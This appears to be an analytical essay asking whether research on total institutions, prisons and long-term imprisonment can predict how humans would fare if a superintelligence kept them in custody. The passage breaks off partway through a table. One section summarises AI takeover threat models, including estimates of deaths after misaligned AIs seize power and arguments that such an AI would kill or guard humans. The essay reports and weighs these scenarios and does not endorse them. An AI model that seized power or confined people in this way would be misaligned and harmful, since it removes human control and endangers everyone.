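# Total institutions and well-provisioned confinement as precedents for human life under AI custody

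## Total institutions and the idea of life under AI custody

AI custody is a possible future in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human or human organisation) keeps people alive and supplies their needs, but also decides the limits of their lives, and they cannot remove it. Nobody has lived under such an arrangement, but prisoners, long-stay psychiatric patients, nursing-home residents, refugees in camps, interned communities and children in institutions all get food and shelter from other people who also run their lives, as do animals in zoos. Researchers have studied these settings for decades. The argument from precedent is the tempting inference from their findings to how people would fare in AI custody.

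How far the argument holds depends on what causes the harm in such places. The usual starting point is the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of the total institution.

### Goffman's concept

Goffman's *Asylums* (1961) draws on a year of fieldwork at St. Elizabeths, a federal psychiatric hospital in Washington, D.C. It defines a total institution as a place where many people in the same situation both live and work, cut off from wider society for a considerable time, and together lead "an enclosed, formally administered round of life". Prisons are the clear example, but Goffman thought their prison-like features also appear in places whose members have broken no law.

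In ordinary modern life people sleep, play and work in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. A total institution removes these separations, so that all of life goes on in one place under one authority. Inmates do everything alongside many others, and the staff treat them all alike and require the same of each. Officials schedule each activity to lead into the next, and all the activities belong to a single plan that supposedly serves the institution's official aims. A small staff supervises a large group of inmates. The staff often work an eight-hour day and belong to the outside world, while the inmates remain inside, and each group tends to see the other through hostile stereotypes.

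Hamilton (2015), in *A world of their own?*, a thesis on the concept of the total institution and its use in fiction, explains that the usual link between work and pay disappears because working and private life are not separate. The authorities have to supply every necessity, and inmates have little money and few choices. Staff also hold power partly by withholding information. Jones and Fowles (1984), in *Total institutions*, describe inmates who cannot control their own futures because nobody tells them what the plans are.

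Goffman sorted total institutions into five rough kinds:

- homes for people whom others regard as incapable and harmless, such as the blind, the aged and the poor;
- places for people thought unable to look after themselves and also an unintended threat, such as mental hospitals and tuberculosis sanatoria;
- places that protect the community from intentional danger, such as jails and prisoner-of-war camps, where the inmates' welfare is not the immediate issue;
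- places that exist for some work-like task, such as barracks, ships and boarding schools;
- retreats from the world, such as monasteries and convents.

In Goffman's account, a newcomer arrives at a total institution with a conception of himself that his home life has supported, and admission removes that support. Staff may give him a number or a new name, put him in standard clothing, confiscate his belongings, look into his past and make him bathe in front of others. Goffman called this the mortification of the self, and he thought it systematic but often unintended. Jones and Fowles summarise the result as a person with many roles reduced to one, that of inmate. The loss can continue after release if he no longer has the habits that outside life requires. This account rests on Goffman's view that the self is less a possession of the individual than something that social arrangements constitute,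 so changing the arrangements changes the person.

Hamilton notes that Goffman made an exception for orphanages and foundling homes, since a child who arrives at birth has not formed a self outside the institution that admission could strip away. The same exception would apply to anyone born into AI custody.

### How far to trust the concept

Goffman did not claim that every total institution has all these features, or that the features occur nowhere else. Jones and Fowles call the concept an ideal type in Max Weber's sense, a deliberately pure model for comparing real places, none of which will fit it exactly. They add that no institution is completely closed. Staff, supplies, visitors and inspectors enter a mental hospital, and discharged patients and accounts of life inside leave it.

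The sociologists Samuel Wallace and Christie Davies, whose objections Hamilton reviews, thought institutions should be compared by how total they are rather than sorted into total and not total. Davies also complained that later writers had applied the term to slums, slavery and even ceremonial dance, until it meant very little. Critics also questioned Goffman's evidence, because he gave no interview transcripts, relied heavily on novels and memoirs, and took much of his picture of shipboard life from Herman Melville's *White-Jacket* (1850), which is a poor guide to a modern merchant ship.

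The most damaging criticism concerns the hospital Goffman studied, St. Elizabeths, which held more than 7,000 patients in the mid-1950s. *Erving Goffman's Asylums and Institutional Culture in the Mid-twentieth-century United States* (2013), by the psychiatrist Matthew Gambino, draws on the writings of patients and staff there. It describes two newspapers that patients founded and used to complain about hospital policy, group therapy in which patients set the direction, and, by 1956, about a dozen patient government groups, some with elected officers. Goffman knew of the newspapers and the patient government but treated them as further instruments of staff control. Patients never speak for themselves at any length in *Asylums*, and it is unclear whether Goffman ever interviewed them systematically.

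Gambino acknowledges limits to his findings. The new activities reached the acute wards more than the back wards, St. Elizabeths spent more per patient than almost any other hospital in the country, and the patients whose experience best matched Goffman's account were the least likely to write for a newspaper. Even so, his findings rule out treating *Asylums* as a neutral measurement of what confinement does. *Asylums revisited*, based on a return visit to the same hospital some twenty years after Goffman, also reports institutionalisation and patients getting round the rules. But it casts doubt on whether the one necessarily follows from the other, and suggests that institutional life may be the best choice for some people.

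So the concept is good for listing what might do harm. It cannot show that any item on the list does.

### Would a superintelligence keep anyone alive?

The case that humans might survive an AI takeover rests mostly on how few resources it would take to keep them alive. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, supposes that misaligned AIs (AIs whose aims go badly against their developers' intentions) have seized effectively all power. If they had no motive to keep humans alive, he thinks everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, and he estimates that the delay would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A tiny motive would therefore be enough. It might come from the AIs' own preferences, or from other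 powerful beings, such as aliens, who would offer the AIs something in exchange for sparing humans.

Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that something defeats it, such as impatience or a race between rival AIs, at about 20 per cent. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and suffices. He then adds the deaths that the takeover itself might cause. Overall, given a takeover, he expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25 per cent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, and the figures are guesses rather than estimates from data.

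*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that survivors could live very well. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers extract something from them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to run their lives badly for its own benefit. If training on human writing left it with even slight goodwill, of the kind most people would feel towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, it could give humanity a small allotment of matter and make life there as good as the allotment permits. Humans would permanently lose nearly everything else in the reachable universe. One commenter objected that the balance is fragile, since slightly less goodwill means extinction. Another accepted that AIs might preserve humans but pointed out that humans would not get to choose what their existence meant.

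Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject this picture. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, calls it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, and treats survival as a niche scenario that should not distract from that. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take the energy of the sun and the biosphere. It would also have a security motive, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them looks easier than watching them forever. He thinks that getting an AI to care about humans even slightly, in a way that survives great capability and reflection, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it.

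In a reply to Soares's post, one commenter argued that most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on minor causes, and that nobody has a theory of AI psychology good enough to rule out a similar trace of concern in an AI. Soares granted that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expected it would then build an optimised imitation of them, much as people who set out to preserve nature might end up redesigning it to their taste. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a faint, accidental concern would attach to the actual humans, and less about the resources needed to spare them. No experiment has settled that, and confidence in either direction seems premature. Custody is likely enough to be worth thinking through, though nobody should plan on it.

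Soares's security argument is that an AI has reason to kill people because they might build a rival AI. An AI that spared them would still have reason to guard them so that they couldn't build one. Another commenter replied that several superintelligent police per person would take few resources compared with feeding that person, and described the result as a human habitat or retirement home.

### Three forms of custody

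These writers imagine quite different lives, and the precedents do not bear on them equally.

In a closely managed enclosure, the AI runs people's daily lives within a bounded habitat. Greenblatt mentions an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere while keeping humans in a shelter. The retirement home and the zoo also fit this category. It comes closest to Goffman's model, though an AI could run an enclosure without handling people in batches or holding them to a timetable.

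In a self-running reservation, humans receive a fixed share of resources and govern themselves. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes something like this, comparing superintelligent rule to the laws of physics, which constrain everything people do without coercing their will. Such a reservation lacks most of the features Goffman identified in total institutions, but it keeps the barrier at the edge and an authority beyond it that the residents cannot dismiss.

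Under a ceiling on human power, people keep the Earth and their own institutions, and the AI intervenes only to stop them from becoming powerful enough to matter. Most people's working day might hardly change. Soares describes a severe version in which humanity is confined to the solar system and kept permanently at a low level of technology, and gives it a low probability.

There is some reason to expect the harsher forms of custody, because they take fewer resources. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping humans alive in a shelter, so an AI with only the faintest concern for humans might provide only the shelter. But he puts both below a billionth of all resources, so the difference would hardly matter to an AI with slightly more concern.

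### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the argument from precedent needs four claims:

1. People whose keepers provide for them but run their lives often fare badly.
2. The arrangement itself causes this, rather than the kind of people confined, poor provision or cruelty.
3. AI custody would share the features that do the harm.
4. Nothing else in AI custody would make up for them.

The claim that people living under institutional control fare badly is the easiest to support, but it proves little on its own. Surveys and clinical studies can test it if they compare inmates with similar people outside and include institutions where residents do well.

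Causation is much harder to establish. People enter nursing homes because they are already frail, and the patients who stay longest in a psychiatric hospital may be those who were most ill when they arrived, so a link between long residence and apathy could run in either direction. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the arrangement for the same residents or move people out at random. Cases where a government confined a whole community also help, because nobody selected the inmates for their frailty. Confinement that people choose is useful because it has the walls and the routine without the compulsion. Comparisons between decent and brutal regimes can show how much of the harm remains without the cruelty.

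Whether AI custody would share the harmful features of total institutions depends on which features those are, and Goffman's own explanation suggests that it might not. In *The Politics of Presentation* (1999), the sociologist Howard Becker points to a passage in which Goffman dismisses the reasons that convents, prisons and armies give for their assaults on the self as rationalisations that arise from managing many people in a small space at little expense. If thrift is the cause, a keeper that can afford several guards for each person has no need to regiment anyone. But extra staff will not remove the harm if it comes from having somebody else decide. Studies that vary residents' control while holding their care constant can help to separate these explanations, and the answer will depend on whether the custody is an enclosure or a ceiling.

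The claim that nothing would compensate for confinement is the hardest to test against precedent. Evidence about company, family, meaningful work and shared purpose can show what makes confinement by other humans easier to bear. But no human keeper has been able to offer an end to disease or a much longer life, and the optimists expect a superintelligence to offer both.

"Faring badly" covers at least three things that researchers measure differently. Felt wellbeing is how people feel, including their mood, distress and satisfaction with their lives. Functioning is what they can do, such as take initiative, keep up relationships, learn and look after themselves. Freedom concerns which choices are open to them and who can take those choices away, and an observer can assess it without asking how anyone feels.

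The three can diverge. Hamilton tells of two women, whom she calls Annie and Zita, who entered the same convent-run home in the west of Ireland in 1958 and spent ten years there. Annie remembered mental cruelty and physical punishment, Zita remembered a strict but benign indifference, and each believed the other had been brainwashed. Their reports of how it felt differ widely, but the gate was locked for both. An inmate may also come to prefer life inside, which raises the score for how confinement feels but doesn't show whether he could still manage outside. A superintelligence could change inmates' preferences much more than any matron could. Greenblatt counts people as killed if an AI rewires their brains to approve of it, even though they would say they were delighted if surveyed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2024), objects even to people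 living as the pets of a friendly machine. His objection concerns freedom, so no finding about contentment could answer it.

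## The pains of imprisonment and what Norwegian prisons remove

The American sociologist Gresham Sykes used the phrase "pains of imprisonment" for what prisoners suffer even where nobody starves or beats them. In *The Society of Captives* (1958), a study of a maximum-security prison for men in New Jersey, he listed five deprivations:

- liberty: prisoners cannot leave, and they lose most of their contact with family and friends;
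- goods and services: they go without possessions and ordinary comforts;
- heterosexual relationships: in a men's prison they lose the company of women as well as sex;
- autonomy: officials' rules and orders settle even the small details of their day;
- security: they have to live among other prisoners who may rob or attack them.

Better provision can make up for the loss of goods and services by supplying good food, private rooms and a shop. It can also do a lot for security, although security depends more on the number of officers and on who lives in the next cell than on material conditions. Money does less for relationships, autonomy and liberty. To keep relationships going, prisoners need the prison to allow visits, telephone calls and leave. They regain autonomy only when staff stop making some of their decisions, and they regain liberty when they leave.

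Norway is a good case for studying how much of the pain of imprisonment remains after a prison system has tried to remove what it can. Its Correctional Service maintains that loss of liberty is the only punishment in a prison sentence.

### Depth, weight, tightness and breadth

Sykes's list names what prisoners lose, but it is less useful for comparing prisons that take away the same things to different degrees or in different ways. COMPEN's *Punishment and Imprisonment in the Nordic Countries* (2019), a presentation from a Cambridge-led research programme in comparative penology, uses four dimensions to make such comparisons.

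*The depth of imprisonment* (Crewe, 2021) defines depth as the degree of control, isolation and difference from the outside world. The deepest units in England and Wales include the Close Supervision Centres, which generally hold men who have killed or seriously assaulted other prisoners or staff, or taken them hostage. In *Exceptionalism in Exceptional Places* (2019), Crewe quotes a man who compared moving from an ordinary prison into a centre with moving from the outside world into prison.

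The weight of imprisonment is how oppressive prisoners find their treatment, above all by staff. *Feeling (Un)safe in Prison* (Martens and Crewe, 2024) quotes a prisoner in England and Wales who told an officer he expected his cellmate to beat him up. The officer pushed him back into the cell, shut the door and told him not to worry.

Tightness is the psychological grip of the prison, which comes from staff assessing and recording prisoners, and from prisoners having to watch themselves as a result. A Norwegian prisoner told Crewe's team that officers had noted in his file that he did not eat dinner at three o'clock but ate pizza at five. Another monitored himself around officers and was especially careful with his sense of humour.

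Breadth is how far the effects of a prison sentence extend beyond the prison, for example through stigma or supervision after release. *'Parole is worse than doing time'* (2026) draws on interviews with eight people on parole from *forvaring*, Norway's indefinite sentence of preventive detention. One of its main themes is that they still felt imprisoned although they were free.

A prison can be bad on one of these dimensions and tolerable on another. Some men in the Close Supervision Centres described the officers as polite and fair, and found it easier to get help there than on ordinary wings. One called his cell a cocoon and did not want to move on. Norwegian units for people serving *forvaring* allowed much more contact with the outside world, including home leave and unaccompanied family visits, and many of the men worked and studied alongside other prisoners. Yet they complained of distant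 officers and constant note-taking, and some felt as cut off as the English prisoners did, with one using the words "hibernation, hopeless, vacuum".

The study behind these accounts used 55 interviews, according to The Society Pages' *The Deep End of Prisons in England and Norway* (2023), so it cannot establish how common each reaction was. But it suggests that the rules about visits and leave may not show how cut off a prisoner feels. The outside world also no longer meant much to some of the English prisoners, partly because they had served so long.

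### Normality in Norwegian prisons

Norwegian law requires prison conditions to resemble those in the rest of society as closely as possible, a rule that officials call the principle of normality. The Norwegian Parliamentary Ombud's *Special Report to the Storting on Extensive Cell Confinement* (2025) describes a typical high-security prison, where prisoners live in units of 6 to 20 cells around a shared sitting area and kitchen. They go to separate buildings for work or school, and have evenings and weekends for cooking, exercise, laundry and family contact.

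Norway's ordinary public services provide prisoners' health care and education. According to *Quality of Prison Life and Physical Environment*, each prisoner also has a contact officer, who advises on rehabilitation and coordinates help from outside. In *Condiments and comparisons*, Crewe describes giving out questionnaires at Bjørgvin prison, on the west coast, in a communal dining room with red Ikea chairs, a bowl of apples and a view of the mountains.

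Staffing accounts for much of the difference from Britain. In 2020 Norway had 1.2 prisoners for each member of staff and the UK had 3.3, according to The Local's *How special is the approach taken by the Norway's prison services?* (2023). Norwegian officers train for two years, as Prison Insider explains, while officers in England and Scotland train for six to eight weeks. Norwegian prison buildings vary more than the photographs suggest, and some of the oldest are in poor condition.

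Most of the photographs are of Halden, a high-security prison for 228 men that opened in 2010. Each man has a private cell with a television and a bathroom. The windows have no bars, but a high wall surrounds the grounds. The men walk between housing and work buildings and shop for their own food, so their days resemble life outside.

Open prisons are much further from the usual idea of a prison. Victor Shammas spent three months on Bastøy, a prison island in the Oslo Fjord, where about 115 men lived in small wooden houses that they ran themselves. They farmed, worked in the forest, and could move around relatively freely. Shammas's article *The pains of freedom* (2014) examines what prisoners find painful in a prison like that.

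England and Wales also have open prisons but use them much less. Kristian Mjåland and colleagues compared the two systems in *Contrasts in freedom* (2021), which Elena Larrauri reviewed for Jotwell in 2024. Open prisons make up 32 per cent of prison capacity in Norway and 6.5 per cent in England and Wales. About half of Norway's sentenced prisoners spend some time in one, compared with 5 per cent in England and Wales. Larrauri also reports that 54 per cent of Norwegian releases are from open prisons, but *Suicide in prison and after release*, a 17-year national cohort study, states that most prisoners leave from high-security units.

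### The comparative survey

COMPEN's researchers gave prisoners in both countries a questionnaire based on the four dimensions. *Nordic penal exceptionalism* (Crewe, Ievins and colleagues, 2022) reports on 13 prisons, with a sample that included men and women in open and closed prisons. Because Norwegian and English prisons differ so much in size and sentence length, the team chose prisons typical of each country instead of matched pairs, then sampled systematically from the units inside them. The 2019 presentation gives results for 806 prisoners in England and Wales and 276 in Norway. Later papers from the same programme report 14 prisons and between 984 and 1,101 respondents.

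Prisoners rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale, and the researchers reversed the scores for negative statements so that a higher score means a better experience. Norway scored 3.22 for autonomy and England and Wales 2.68, one of the widest gaps in the survey. Norwegian prisons seem to give back some control over daily life. But 3.22 is only slightly above the midpoint, and Norway's average scores for tightness (2.88) and restriction (2.84), one of two scales for depth, were below it.

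Scores on the other scale, psychological depth, were almost the same, at 3.33 in Norway and 3.29 in England and Wales. The presentation does not list the statements behind this scale, so the similarity is hard to interpret.

The individual statements are more informative. The table gives the percentage of prisoners who agreed with each, in shortened wording, from COMPEN.

| Dimension | Statement | Norway | England and Wales |
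|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment and degradation | This prison is doing harm to me | 31.6 | 43.9 |
| Punishment and degradation | My experience here is painful | 23.2 | 38.9 |
| Weight | I feel cared about most of the time | 59.6 | 29.3 |
| Depth | The buildings and layout feel very oppressive | 27.4 | 44.8 |
| Depth | I have no privacy | 40.0 | 58.3 |
| Depth | I feel cut off from the outside world | 56.1 | 66.4 |
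| Depth | I feel a long way from freedom | 51.2 | 60.4 |
| Tightness | I cannot influence or understand decisions about me | 42.1 | 55.6 |
| Tightness | The system treats me more like a number than a person | 41.4 | 62.6 |
| Breadth | I worry that I will never shake off this sentence | 32.6 | 48.5 |

Norwegian prisoners were twice as likely to feel cared about, and much less likely to find the building oppressive. The mean scores differed significantly on every statement in the table except the two about feeling cut off and feeling far from freedom. Norway's percentages were still about ten points lower on both, so this is weak evidence that the countries are alike in these respects. Still, we would expect this pattern if good architecture and considerate staff relieve much of the unpleasantness of a prison but do less about separation from other people. Even in Norway, the more humane of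 the two systems, over half of respondents felt cut off.

A survey of this kind may also understate how much better Norwegian prisons are, because prisoners judge their own prison against what they expect and could give the same answer about very different conditions. Martens and Crewe found that prisoners in England and Wales had a narrower idea of safety that took constant vigilance for granted. One man said he did not feel cared for but did not expect to be. Norwegian prisoners assumed that staff would respond to their fears and were very disappointed when staff did not.

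#### Safety

Of the deprivations on Sykes's list, safety has the strongest evidence of improvement. On the three-item scale that Martens and Crewe built from the same survey, Norwegian prisoners averaged 3.86 and prisoners in England and Wales 3.35. In interviews, the Norwegians rarely mentioned the risk of physical harm. Smaller wings let them get to know the people around them quickly, and staff tended to step in before quarrels grew. When one man told officers that other prisoners were after him, the officers arranged his transfer the same day. Prisoners in England and Wales described assaults over drug debts and said there were too few officers to arrive in time.

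Martens and Crewe then found that the country itself made no significant difference once they accounted for prisoners' relations with staff and with each other, problems with drugs and whether the prison was open. This suggests that Norway's advantage comes from conditions another prison system could copy. The evidence is correlational, though, and prisoners rated both their safety and their relationships on the same form, so a generally unhappy prisoner would probably have rated both low.

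This safety depends partly on surveillance. Norwegian prisoners tended to think that searches, risk assessments and cameras were there to protect them, and one said he would have worried more without them. The same measures can make a prison feel tighter.

#### Comfort or openness?

Of the Norwegian respondents, 47.9 per cent were in open prisons, against 9.4 per cent in England and Wales. Crewe and colleagues attribute Norway's better results mainly to its open prisons, which are better and more widely used. Martens and Crewe report that prisoners' experiences of inhumanity and punitiveness were more alike when Crewe and colleagues compared only closed prisons.

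The survey's headline comparison is in large part between open and closed prisons, so it can't isolate the effect of comfort. Prisoners probably benefit from having their own bathroom, but they seem to benefit more from moving about freely and organising their own household.

Van Ginneken and Crewe (2025), in *Explaining experiences of punishment and degradation in prisons*, found that prisoners on English wings perceived more punishment and degradation on average than those on Norwegian wings, but that these perceptions also varied substantially between wings within each country. The perceptions were related to treatment by staff and restrictions on prisoners, among other factors. Prisoners also reported more self-harm on wings where perceived degradation was higher. The direction of that link is uncertain, since prisons may place people who are already in distress on more restrictive wings.

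### What prisoners at Halden complain about

Halden is the obvious place to look for pain that remains despite good provision. Researchers surveyed men held there about their cells, the buildings, the services and the staff, then interviewed dozens who were willing to say more. They describe the results in an essay for Inquest, a publication dedicated to ending mass incarceration.

The men overwhelmingly liked having their own cells, where they could avoid conflict and calm down. They did not have the worries about safety that they would have had elsewhere, and physical violence at Halden is exceptionally rare. But none of the interviewees thought the surroundings had any therapeutic effect, and most described pains like those in ordinary prisons. They missed their families, and being unable to grieve or celebrate with them or take part in their children's lives was among the worst things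 about being there. They also felt that life was passing them by.

The prisoners often spoke about autonomy, mostly in small matters. Staff decided how long a telephone call lasted, when a man saw a doctor and whether he could take a walk. One man said "everything you do, they decide", and some said that asking permission for such things made them feel like children.

The promise of normality may even have made this worse, because it gave prisoners a standard that prison life didn't meet, such as when they had to walk in line through a metal detector. Several interviewees said that Halden was more run-down or more restrictive than press coverage had led them to expect.

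The interviewees were volunteers and the essay gives no percentages, so its findings cannot be compared with the COMPEN scores. But the essay does help explain those scores. A prison can offer more autonomy than most others and still leave prisoners with very little, because adults outside make hundreds of small decisions a day without asking anyone.

### Locked in for most of the day

The complaints at Halden are evidence of what remains when provision is good only if provision there really was good. The Norwegian Parliamentary Ombud, whose office inspects places of detention to prevent inhuman treatment, examined ten high-security prisons in 2023 and 2024. Inspectors talked to 213 prisoners and held 227 interviews with prison and health staff.

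The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture recommends that every prisoner spend at least eight hours a day outside the cell, in meaningful and varied activities. At all ten prisons, the inspectors found people locked in their cells for 17 to 22 hours a day. These prisoners had done nothing to cause it, and neither a court nor the prison had formally decided to isolate them.

Halden also kept many men in their cells for most of the day. On a randomly chosen weekday, fewer than half of the men had a full programme of work or education, which the Correctional Service counts as four hours. About a quarter had a half-day programme, and staff locked them in for at least 17 hours. Just under a quarter had no programme and spent more than 20 hours a day in their cells. In the restrictive units, some men with no isolation order spent over 22 hours a day in their cells.

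Conditions in Oslo were similar on a larger scale. One unit had 222 places but only 45 jobs. Across 200 of those places, prisoners without a programme spent an average of 20.5 hours a day locked in.

The causes were mostly shortages of staff and space. All ten prisons were short of staff, and regulations for high-security prisons generally require an officer to be present when prisoners are together, so prisoners are locked in their cells when no officer is available. Froland, one of the newest prisons, has room to offer full-time work to only 70 per cent of its prisoners.

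An instruction from the Directorate of the Correctional Service may have made things worse. In 2019 Norwegian courts gave sentence reductions to prisoners whom staff had confined for more than 22 hours a day without a lawful decision. The Directorate then told every prison to offer all prisoners at least two hours of association a day. The Ombud thinks this blurred the distinction between ordinary prison life and isolation, because two hours is also the minimum for people in formal isolation.

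In the most recent count, in 2024, more than 900 prisoners had less than eight hours out of their cells, up from 600 at the end of 2022. Both figures come from one-day surveys with many sources of error, and the Ombud treats them as minimum estimates. Norway's prison population averaged about 3,200 in 2019, so the problem affects a large share of prisoners.

Health care is another reason for doubt. The Ombud left it to a separate report, but warned the Ministry of Justice in 2023 of critical and potentially life-threatening conditions at Bredtveit, a women's prison. Mental illness among Norwegian prisoners has increased markedly, and *Quality of Prison Life and Physical Environment* calls the available treatment insufficient.

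These findings make Norwegian closed prisons a much weaker test of which pains remain when prisoners lose only their liberty. Almost every cell in a high-security prison holds one person, so a prisoner locked in for 20 hours is also alone for 20 hours. Isolation has well-documented effects of its own, including anxiety, apathy, poor concentration and severe depression. The single cell that men at Halden valued as a refuge can amount to solitary confinement when staff don't unlock it. A man who complains that staff decide everything may be objecting to imprisonment itself, or to a shortage of officers that keeps him locked in his cell.

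In June 2019, the month COMPEN presented its survey results, the Ombud complained to parliament that many prisoners were alone in their cells for long periods. The complaint followed 20 visits to high-security prisons between 2014 and 2018. Some conditions had worsened by the time of the Ombud's later visits, several years after the survey results, but some of the pain that COMPEN measured in closed Norwegian prisons may still have come from isolation that more staff could have prevented.

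### Open prisons and the pains of freedom

Open prisons are a cleaner test because the Ombud's findings about cell confinement concern high-security prisons. *Contrasts in freedom* compared the experiences of 728 prisoners in open and closed prisons in the two countries. Larrauri reports in Jotwell that in Norway the same five problems ranked highest in both kinds of prison: missing somebody, missing social life, and feeling that they had let down family or friends, that their sentence was unfairly long, and that their life was going to waste. Prisoners in open prisons felt these problems less severely. Mjåland and colleagues conclude that open prisons can relieve at least some of the pains of imprisonment.

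None of the five problems is about comfort. Missing people and missing social life are part of what Sykes meant by the loss of liberty, and the feeling of a wasted life may be too. Guilt towards family and resentment about the length of the sentence come from having committed a crime and been punished for it, so a person confined for another reason might have neither. The other three may be effects of confinement itself, but the survey could not separate them from the effects of conviction, because everyone in it was serving a sentence.

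Open prisons also create their own difficulties, which Shammas called the pains of freedom, developing Crewe's work on how Sykes's pains have changed over time. Larrauri's review describes the general problem of a prisoner with one foot inside and one foot outside, who has to regulate himself continuously, as though he were always on trial. He has to do this much less in a closed prison, where locked doors limit what he can do.

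The difficulty is greater where prisoners go out every day. People in Spain's open prisons have to carry on some activity outside and return only to sleep, but prison rules still apply to them while they are out. Officials require them to look for work and keep it, avoid drugs and stay away from suspect friends. Prisoners there felt much of this was nobody else's business. In COMPEN's terms, an open prison is less deep than a closed one but can be as tight or tighter, and can have more breadth.

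Prisoners are still at least somewhat better off in open prisons. Leira, a small open prison in Trondheim for people with drug problems, stood out in a national survey for how content its prisoners were. But *Navigating the ‘pains of freedom’ in open prisons* (2026), based on long fieldwork at Leira, starts from the view that even less punitive prisons are painful and takes up Shammas's question. The shortages have affected open prisons too. *‘Exceptional’ Open Prisons Under Pressure* (Nyvoll, 2025) uses fieldwork and interviews with 51 prisoners at Bastøy and Leira to examine both prisons during a period of austerity, instability and distrust.

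The larger problem with comparing open and closed prisons is that officials choose who goes where. In Norway, people with sentences of up to two years can usually serve them in an open prison, and the law requires officials to consider moving people with longer sentences to one for the last part of their term. To qualify for an open prison in England and Wales, a prisoner must have less than two years left and be assessed as low-risk. People in open prisons will therefore tend to be less dangerous and closer to going home than people in closed ones. A father who expects to be home by summer may miss his children less acutely, whatever his prison is like.

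Larrauri adds that people often end up in closed prisons because they have no job, no family support or a drug problem. Such people might well report more distress in any prison.

Selection is less of a worry in Norway than it would be in England, because Norway's generous rules put half of its sentenced prisoners through open prisons, which therefore cannot be taking only a well-behaved few. Martens and Crewe show that the national samples in the COMPEN data were similar in age, in the share of people who had been to prison before and in the time they had spent in their current prison. But the residents of open and closed prisons within each country may still have differed from each other. Without random allocation, or a study that follows the same people from one type of prison to the other, the size of the benefit from openness remains uncertain.

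However, selection cannot explain why the pains persist in open prisons. If anything, it should have made them less visible, because most people there had short sentences or little time left. They were also spared the long hours of lock-up that the Ombud found in high-security prisons, and many ran their own households. They still counted missing somebody and feeling that their lives were being wasted among their worst problems.

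## How people adapt to life sentences and very long confinement

Most people in Norway's open prisons will be home within a few years. People serving life for murder may spend longer in prison than they had lived before they entered it, yet researchers have generally found that those further into their sentences report less distress. Criminologists usually call this adaptation, but the word can mean four things:

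- less distress: a prisoner feels less pain, fear or anger than at the beginning;
- better functioning: he manages his time, his temper and his relationships better;
- a life judged worth living: he finds enough in it to want it to go on;
- narrowed wants: he stops wanting what he cannot have.

A prisoner who has stopped wanting visitors will be less upset when nobody visits, so wanting less can reduce distress even if conditions have not improved.

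### The fear of deterioration

In *Psychological Survival* (1972), the sociologists Stanley Cohen and Laurie Taylor described how prisoners endured long sentences. Cohen and Taylor thought psychologists were measuring the wrong things. According to *Swimming with the Tide* (Crewe, Hulley and Wright, 2016), the prisoners talked obsessively about the passage of time, making and losing friends, losing their identity, and their fear of deteriorating, but never brought up their reaction times or whether they had become more introverted.

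Cohen and Taylor argued that a prisoner cannot treat a sentence of this length as a pause in his real life. He has to conclude either that his life ended when he entered prison or that prison is where he will live it. Prisoners also tried to make the time manageable. The Psychologist repeats the advice that a new arrival at Durham Prison got about serving 20 years: "It's easy, do it five years at a time."

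Prisoners can fear deteriorating without actually deteriorating, and studies that tested long-term prisoners have mostly found no serious decline in their cognitive abilities or self-esteem. Questionnaires also seem to contradict Cohen and Taylor. In 1978 the researcher Richards gave a list of 20 problems to 22 men in a British high-security prison, and later researchers gave it to 49 men in American maximum-security prisons and 18 Americans serving life without parole. All three groups rated missing somebody among their worst problems, and feeling suicidal and being afraid of going mad among their least severe.

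But men may play down such fears on a form, and two of the researchers acknowledged that prisoners feel pressure to look as if they are coping. One of them, Flanagan, later interviewed long-term prisoners and did find a fear of deterioration.

### Zamble's long-term results

Most of this research compares different people at different points in their sentences. The psychologists Edward Zamble and Frank Porporino instead followed prisoners in Canada over time, and Zamble reported on the long-term prisoners in 1992. He found that they were considerably distressed at the start of their sentences and slowly improved afterwards, which he attributed to how little prison life changes.

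The men also withdrew from the prison's loose social networks. They kept their emotional ties with people outside, became more positive about the criminal justice system and thought more and more about the future. Zamble wrote that they sometimes seemed to be "living within a world of their own, inside the prison".

Zamble followed the same men over time, so the improvement cannot be due to courts having sentenced a different kind of person in earlier years, and it is good evidence that distress tends to fall. The withdrawal is harder to interpret, because avoiding other prisoners may be a sensible way to stay out of trouble or a sign that a prisoner has given up on company. Zamble and Porporino compared imprisonment to a deep freeze. If they were right, prisoners should be able to resume their old habits after release.

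### Problems at different stages of a life sentence

The largest recent study is *Experiencing long term imprisonment from young adulthood* (Crewe, Hulley and Wright, 2019). It covers people in England and Wales who were convicted of murder and given a life sentence when they were 25 or younger, with a tariff (the minimum term before possible release) of at least 15 years. The team received completed surveys from 294 men and 19 women, a response rate of 69 per cent, and interviewed nearly 150 people.

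*Re-examining the Problems of Long-Term Imprisonment* (Hulley, Crewe and Wright, 2015) used a version of Richards's list expanded to 39 problems. Each man rated how often he had each problem and how hard it was to deal with, both from 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a severity score of up to 25, and scored a problem as 0 if the man never had it.

The table gives the men's average scores for seven problems. "Very early" means the first sixth of the tariff, "early" means from a sixth to a third, "middle" means from a third to two-thirds, and "late" means from two-thirds to the end. The last column is for men still in prison at or past the end of their tariff.

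| Problem | Very early | Early | Middle | Late | Tariff served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing somebody | 19.55 | 17.19 | 17.56 | 17.14 | 10.20 |
| Feeling that the sentence is unfairly long | 17.13 | 14.97 | 10.77 | 8.92 | 5.90 |
| Losing the best years of your life | 17.09 | 16.02 | 13.79 | 12.68 | 10.35 |
| Having to follow other people's rules and orders | 16.47 | 15.32 | 13.51 | 15.07 | 11.74 |
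| Missing social life | 15.24 | 13.64 | 11.95 | 10.93 | 7.70 |
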